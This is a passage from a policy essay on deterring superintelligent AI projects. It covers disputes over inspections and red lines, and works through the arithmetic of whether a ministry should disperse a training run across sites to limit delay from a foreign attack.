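The two sides also disagree about inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM, would let states use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's projects. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied, which might make states more willing to accept inspections. MIRI calls it circular to rely on threats for access, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to attack. It would prefer red lines that outsiders can see earlier, such as the production of advanced chips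 or their concentration in data centers. But a ministry that divided its chips among many small sites would also weaken a red line based on concentration.

### How likely an attack has to be

A rough calculation shows how much the value of dispersal depends on the threat. If DiLoCo needs 1.6 times as much computing, spreading the 100-day run over ten sites adds 60 days whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose an attack halfway through destroys six of the sites. The other four would need 200 days to finish the remaining 80 days of work, 120 more than planned. If the ministry had used a single site and backed up the model, it might have needed about 730 days to rebuild.

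Dispersal would therefore save 610 days if an attack came, at a certain cost of 60 days. It would reduce the expected delay only if the chance of an attack were above

60 ÷ 610 ≈ 10%.

With fast private fiber, the ministry could limit the certain delay from dispersal to about five days, and dispersal would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were only about 1%. But if the government could move the program to civilian data centers within a month of an attack, dispersal would save very little time.

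No domestic exemption can protect the ministry in this way, because the ministry's own AI laws won't stop a foreign government willing to bomb a data center. If nobody is likely to attack, though, the ministry pays for protection it doesn't need.
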